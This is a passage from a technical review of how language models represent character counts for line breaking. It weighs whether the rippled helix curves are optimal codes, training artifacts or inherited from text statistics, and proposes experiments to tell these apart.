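The evenly spaced line gives 82% of the improvement that the helix gives. The helix's advantage of 1.1 characters is larger than the variation between training runs, so the extra coordinates seem to help. But the advantage is small compared with the effects of other choices in the experiment. Regression on the count and the evenly spaced line use the same direction and the same straight target, and differ mainly in the form of the loss, but their errors are 0.5 apart. Enlarging the target further for the model's own curve in the principal components reduced its error from 9.6 to 7.8. The researchers chose the size and spread of the helix's target using separate validation documents, then used the same settings for the line.

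The comparison also doesn't test a straight code against a curved one, because the line target controls only one coordinate of the activation and the waves in the other directions can remain. The layers after layer 5 also keep the weights they learned with the original curve. A helix may work better with those layers because it resembles that curve, even if a model trained from the start with a straight code would do just as well.

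The experiment shows that most of the gain comes from supervising the right quantity in the right directions. The same ideal helix gave 7.3 in the helix frame and 13.2 in the principal components. If the bend were essential, the line should have recovered much less. Pulling activations towards the model's own curve also worked less well than pulling them towards a simplified helix in the same directions, which counts somewhat against the view that the model's curve is already the optimal code. The curve may instead be a compromise between line breaking and the model's other tasks, which would fit the losses on MMLU and GSM8K.

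The ideal helix makes just under one turn, so the experiment can test whether one turn is better than a line, but not whether two or three turns are better than one.

The waves mattered more in Todd and colleagues' experiment on month arithmetic. In the best configurations, training with ideal circles at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 raised the model's accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, compared with 60.5% for an evenly spaced line and 61.9% for the model's own mean positions. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings on a separate range of sums, geometric supervision and ordinary fine-tuning both reached 62.8%.

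This experiment also varied the number of waves in the training target. Training with only period 2 gave about 63% accuracy. Accuracy was highest with four periods, and with more than six it was lower than with period 2 alone. But these periods come from decimal notation, so the result is weak evidence about the slow waves in a character count. Patching the trained circles into the original model again changed almost nothing, raising accuracy only to 37.3%.

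### Removing only the ripples

Ablating the whole subspace deletes the monotone component, the slowest wave and the faster waves together. If this damages line breaking, then line breaking depends on something in that subspace, but the result can't show whether the ripples matter, because losing the slowest wave alone could cause the same damage. Substituting mean vectors has the same limitation, since it moves all the waves to the new count at once.

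None of these studies removes only the higher harmonics. Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the leading components of Haiku's curve, and Todd and colleagues zeroed the top three or six in Llama-3.1-8B. T-Tech didn't intervene on the curves in open models. The block-averaging test in GPT-2 comes closer because it removes fast waves, but it leaves the slow ripple.

Haiku would be a good model on which to run the missing experiment, because waves with whole numbers of cycles describe its curve nearly as well as principal components do. Different harmonics on a circle lie in perpendicular planes, so one could delete the waves with two and three cycles without changing the one with a single cycle. If the three waves were equally strong, the remaining curve would be 3.7 times shorter. The resolution argument predicts that small errors would grow by the same factor, provided that the noise enters after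 the model has estimated the count. However, if later layers used only the slowest wave, line breaking would barely change.

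## How to tell an optimization artifact from an optimal code

If line breaking survived the removal of the faster waves, the ripples in Haiku's curve could be leftovers of training. Damage to line breaking wouldn't prove that the ripples are optimal, because later layers learn to use whatever code the earlier layers produce, even if a different code could have replaced it from the start. To separate the two explanations, we need to define each one so that an experiment could rule it out.

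### What would refute each claim

Gurnee and colleagues claim that a rippled code is better than its alternatives. For a code with k dimensions and vectors of typical length R, the claim is

L(rippled code) < L(any code without ripples), at the same k and R,

where L is the model's next-token loss after the rest of the model has trained with that code in place. The alternatives include a straight line, an arc and a single loop. The claim fails if any of them reaches the same loss. The rest of the model has to train on each code, since otherwise the comparison favours the code that the later layers already know.

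An optimization artifact comes from the course of training and can be removed without lasting harm to performance. It should therefore vary with the random seed, the scale of the initial weights or the length of training, or the model should do equally well without it after retraining. The artifact claim fails if the ripples have the same frequencies in every run and removing them raises the loss even after the later layers have adapted.

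Variation between runs is informative only when their losses are equal. A run with a different curve and a higher loss may have stopped at a worse solution, as can happen in the attraction-and-repulsion simulation. Two runs can also learn the same curve in differently rotated coordinates, so researchers have to compare similarity matrices or frequencies instead of raw vectors.

Training runs can agree on a code that isn't optimal, because they share their training text. For example, word counts alone produce the rippled circle of months in word2vec, so every seed should give it. Its ripples are neither an accident of training nor a compromise forced by a shortage of dimensions. One could test whether a curve is inherited from the text by changing the text's statistics and checking whether the curve changes too. Testing for a trade-off would mean keeping the text the same and changing the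 noise, the width or the readout.

### Strong waves arrive first

In some simple models, the number of ripples depends on when training stops. In 2019, Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that linear networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and in 2025 Karkada and three co-authors showed the same for word2vec-like models.

Suppose gradient descent adjusts a set of vectors until their inner products match a table with eigenvalues λ, and the vectors start out very short. The variance s that the code holds along one wave then approximately follows

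ds/dt = 2s(λ − s), which gives s(t) = λ / (1 + (λ/s₀ − 1)·exp(−2λt)),

where s₀ is the starting value. The wave grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at λ. It reaches half its final strength at time ln(λ/s₀ − 1)/(2λ), so a wave with a third of the eigenvalue takes almost three times as long.

For values on a circle whose co-occurrence extends across a quarter of the range, the formulas of Karkada and colleagues imply that the eigenvalues of the first four pairs of waves are in the ratio 1 : 0.32 : 0.15 : 0.09. If every pair starts at a ten-thousandth of the first pair's final strength, the second pair takes 2.7 times as long as the first to reach half its final strength, the third 5.3 times and the fourth 8.6 times. With the same data and number of dimensions, the curve would be almost a plain loop if training stopped at twice the first pair's time. At four times, it would have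 a ripple with two cycles, and at seven times it would also have one with three cycles.

Ringing can distinguish this kind of early stopping from a shortage of dimensions. A truncated code with equal weights rings strongly, but a code that stopped growing early keeps its uneven weights and rings little. In this example, at four times the first pair's time, the similarity falls to about −0.53 and hardly rises again. Early stopping alone would therefore not explain the ringing that Gurnee and colleagues measured in Haiku.

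Some of this behaviour carries over to attention, although transformers are not linear. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* solves the training dynamics of a simplified transformer on regression tasks and finds that the input covariance sets separate timescales, so the model learns in stages. Karkada and colleagues also cite evidence that language models learn pairwise word statistics before more complex ones. If so, an inherited curve should appear early in training, possibly before any layer uses it. A curve for a computed quantity, such as a character count, can appear only once the model has learned to compute that quantity.

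### A small transformer learning to break lines

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, ICML 2026 workshop) reports this pattern in a small transformer trained to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a fixed line width. The model went through an abrupt change, driven mainly by the formation of a one-dimensional curve on which the character counts lie in order, and began to predict line breaks accurately at the same time.

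Chaudhari also removed the subspace of the count at different stages of training. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, removing the subspace raised the loss more and more and made the model less likely to predict a line break, so the model came to use the count as the curve formed. But removing the whole subspace can't show whether the model needs a rippled curve or could use a straight one.

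The change looked like a saddle escape. A saddle is a point where the loss has zero slope but curves downwards in some direction. Training slows near it until the weights have moved far enough in that direction. The formula above behaves the same way, since a wave with no variance doesn't grow and one with very little grows exponentially. Chaudhari found a direction in which the loss temporarily curved downwards, and the updates to the attention weights had low rank, meaning they changed the weights in only a few directions. If ripples form by the same mechanism, each faster wave should have its own delay, and the number of dimensions in the count curve should grow in steps.

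Reducing the scale of the initial weights steadily slowed the change, as the formula predicts. Making the initial weights ten times smaller cuts s₀ by a factor of 100, so the first pair in the example takes one and a half times as long. But the final strength λ doesn't depend on s₀, so the initial scale would affect the ripples only if training ended before the faster waves had grown. Testing for an artifact would require comparing the finished curves at each scale as well as the time they took to form.

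With a fixed line width, the model needs a precise count only near the end of the line. The resolution argument would then predict that counts lie further apart and the curve bends more often there. The circular similarity argument treats every count alike, so it predicts evenly spaced counts. Measuring the distance between neighbouring counts along the line would distinguish the two arguments without any intervention.

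### A transformer that learned a straight line

Training can also produce a scalar code with no ripples. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer transformers with about 50,000 parameters on a hidden ordering of 10, 15 or 20 items. Training used only comparisons between neighbours, and the test used pairs further apart. When a model succeeded, its item embeddings lay close to a line. For 15 items, an item's position along the first principal component had a correlation of 0.96 with its rank.

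Singh attributes the line to weight decay. Suppose the model compares items by their positions along one fixed direction w, and each item must lie at least γ beyond the previous one. Any component perpendicular to w makes a vector longer without helping the comparison, so the shortest vectors that satisfy the rule form an evenly spaced line. Runs without weight decay never formed such a line in the experiments.

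The argument depends on the fixed direction. For 150 values, a line with neighbours γ apart in that direction has a total squared length of about 281,000γ². If neighbours could be γ apart in any direction, a circle would need only about 85,500γ², less than a third as much. The same weight decay can therefore favour a line or a circle, depending on how the model reads the code. In a transformer that predicts line breaks, several attention heads read the count at different offsets, so Singh's result doesn't imply that a line would be best there.

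The line was also temporary. Accuracy on neighbouring pairs reached its maximum almost at once. Accuracy on distant pairs and the share of variance along the line rose together much later, then declined as training continued. Singh reports the geometry at the checkpoint with the best accuracy on distant pairs. A researcher who measured only the final model would see a less orderly code, even though accuracy on the training data had not changed. Character-count curves might change in the same way during training, so measuring them at several checkpoints would be useful.

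### Other checkpoints, seeds and settings

The geometry of whole activations in larger models also changes during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed two open model families, OLMo2 and Pythia, with measures such as RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use. The loss fell almost steadily while the geometry went through a warm-up, then expanded, then compressed, so a falling loss doesn't imply that the geometry has settled. Because these measures cover everything in the last layer, they can't show whether the curve for a count gains or loses ripples.

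*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the last activation into scores for each token, depends on training settings such as the batch size, but the effective rank of the last activation hardly changes. If the same is true of scalar codes, the vectors of a probe or a feature dictionary could differ between runs even when the mean activations agree.

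The closest evidence on seeds comes from modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after division by a fixed number. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that small changes in the settings and initial weights led small transformers to qualitatively different solutions. This could be consistent with a trade-off theory if the solutions had equal losses. The theory would then predict a set of equally good codes, and the seed would determine which one a network learned.

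Number representations vary less between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that transformers and linear recurrent networks learn the same frequencies for number tokens whichever optimizer trains them, but that the models differ in how well a probe can read a number's remainder from those frequencies. The frequencies therefore appear to come from the text and how it is split into tokens, while how well the remainder can be read also depends on the architecture and optimizer. Ripple frequencies might likewise come from the text and its tokenization, whether or not training then sharpens them.

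*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found ordered curves for bracket depth and a table cell's column in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, which suggests that such curves don't depend on one company's training run. But in all three models, the order of bracket depths was already present at the embedding layer. That order could come directly from the tokens, so the agreement between models may have little to do with the trade-off.

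An optimal code should change with a model's size and training text, so the differences between the learned position embeddings of GPT-2, OPT and Galactica don't show that any of them is an artifact. Luo and Love raise the possibility that the strong oscillations in GPT-2 and OPT-350M are artifacts, but only variation between runs with the same size, text and settings would point to one. Their comparison with a randomly initialized table does rule out the starting vectors as the source of the patterns, since the trained patterns are different.

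### Tests that would separate the explanations

The table lists what each explanation predicts. In the last column, "in part" means a study changed the right variable but either changed something else too or measured a different outcome.

| Test | Trade-off code | Curve inherited from the text | Artifact of training | Has it been run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the model, keeping the text and settings | More cycles; under truncation, ringing then fades | No change once the strong waves fit | No steady trend | In part, for position embeddings |
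| Train on lines of 300 characters instead of 150 | Longer period or more turns, depending on the version | Slowest wave becomes longer | If training stops early, twice as many waves | In part: Todd and colleagues measured counts up to 300 in one model |
| Add noise to the activations in training | Fewer turns | Same frequencies | Same frequencies, or changes unrelated to the noise | No |
| Train from scratch with a fixed code without ripples | Higher loss | Similar loss, if later layers don't use the ripples | Same loss | In part: Todd and colleagues compared a line with a helix in fine-tuning |
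| Repeat with new seeds | Same loss, and the same frequencies if one code is best | Same frequencies | Different frequencies, same loss | In part, for modular addition |
| Train longer | Settles when the loss does | Settles at the heights that the text predicts | Keeps changing while the loss is flat | In part: Chaudhari and Singh |
| Remove only the higher harmonics, then retrain the later layers | Loss rises | Little change | No change | No |

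The noise test is useful because the resolution argument predicts a specific number of turns for a helix at each noise level. The test would add noise of fixed size relative to the count's part of the activation and prevent the model from enlarging that part to compensate. An inherited curve might lose some of its fast waves in the noise, but there is no reason to expect its remaining variance to shift to slower ones.

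Training with more seeds takes little compute in a model as small as Chaudhari's, but the test also needs the other rows of the table. If ten seeds gave the same two-cycle ripple, that would be evidence against an accident of initialization. The code could still be inherited rather than optimal, or it could stop growing at the same point each time because every run has the same length.

### Doubling the line width, with numbers

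Suppose researchers train one small transformer on lines of 150 characters and another on lines of 300, with the same width and number of training steps. The next table gives the expected waves under each of five versions of the explanations.

| Explanation | Lines of 150 | Lines of 300 | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity argument, limited to two pairs of waves | Periods of 150 and 75 | Periods of 300 and 150 | Lowest similarity moves from a distance of 43 to 87 |
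| Helix with the least error, noise level 0.2 | 2 turns, period 75 | 2 turns, period 150 | Error rises from 4.2 to 8.4 characters |
| Helix that keeps neighbouring counts equally far apart | 2 turns, period 75 | 4 turns, period 75 | Turns lie half as far apart |
| Text statistics with a reach of 37.5 characters | Slowest wave has a period of 206 | Slowest wave has a period of 367 | Top three components fall from 66% to 51% of the variance |
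| The same reach on a circle, with training stopped early | Periods of 150 and 75 | Periods of 300, 150, 100 and 75 | Number of waves doubles |

The resolution argument appears in two rows because it depends on what stays fixed. The noise and the vector length determine how close together the turns of a helix can lie, so when the number of counts doubles, the code with the smallest error keeps its two turns and fits the extra counts along them. Keeping neighbouring counts as far apart as before would take four turns, which would shrink the gap between turns from 1.22 to 0.61 times the typical vector length. At a noise level of 0.2, the chance that noise crosses half that gap in one direction would rise from about 0.1% to 6%, so such a code would need less noise or another dimension.

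The last row comes from the growth formula. For text statistics with reach ℓ, the eigenvalue of a wave with period p is about

2ℓ / (1 + (2πℓ/p)²),

which contains the period but not the length of the line. If the loss weights every pair of counts equally, a wave with a period of 75 characters then takes the same time to grow in both models. Stopping at that point leaves two pairs of waves for the short lines and four for the long ones. A limit on the number of dimensions does the opposite, because it keeps the number of waves and stretches their periods.

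The period fitted to the first two principal components is a poor outcome measure for this test because the curve can appear to stretch when the code's reach hasn't changed. Todd and colleagues' fitting method gives an exponential code with a reach of 7.5 characters a period of 156 on lines of 150 characters and 307 on lines of 300.

Similarity at a fixed distance is more informative. For two counts 20 characters apart, the similarity argument with two equal pairs of waves predicts a centred cosine of 0.28 on short lines and 0.79 on long ones. The exponential code with a reach of 37.5 characters gives an uncentred cosine of 0.59 at both widths. Centring would change this value slightly, so researchers should report both centred and uncentred cosines.

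Todd and colleagues measured counts up to 300 in a model already trained on ordinary text. Their measurements show whether an existing code keeps the same period beyond the range used to find it, but not which code a model would learn if every line in its training text were 300 characters long.

### How small a difference in loss to expect

An optimal code is defined by the model's own loss, but most experiments on these curves measure something else. Todd and colleagues scored the line and helix targets by line-breaking error. They also measured the loss of some of their models on 600 ordinary web documents, in bits per byte. The loss was 0.709 for the original Llama-3.1-8B, 0.712 after ordinary fine-tuning on line breaks, and 0.717 after training towards the ideal helix. Training towards the helix therefore improved line breaking but made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary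 text. They did not report this loss for the straight-line target, so their results can't rank the two codes by it.

The benefit to look for is small. If a better code saved 0.1 bits at each line break in text wrapped at 150 characters, the average loss would fall by only about 0.0007 bits per byte, because each line contains one break. The side effect of the helix training, 0.008 bits per byte, is about 12 times as large. The benefit would be smaller still in a corpus where only some documents have a fixed line width.

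A fair comparison would therefore train the whole model from scratch on wrapped text with each code in place, using several seeds per code, and report the loss at line ends separately from the loss elsewhere. If the loss differed less between the rippled and non-rippled codes than between seeds, the experiment could not show that the ripples were optimal.
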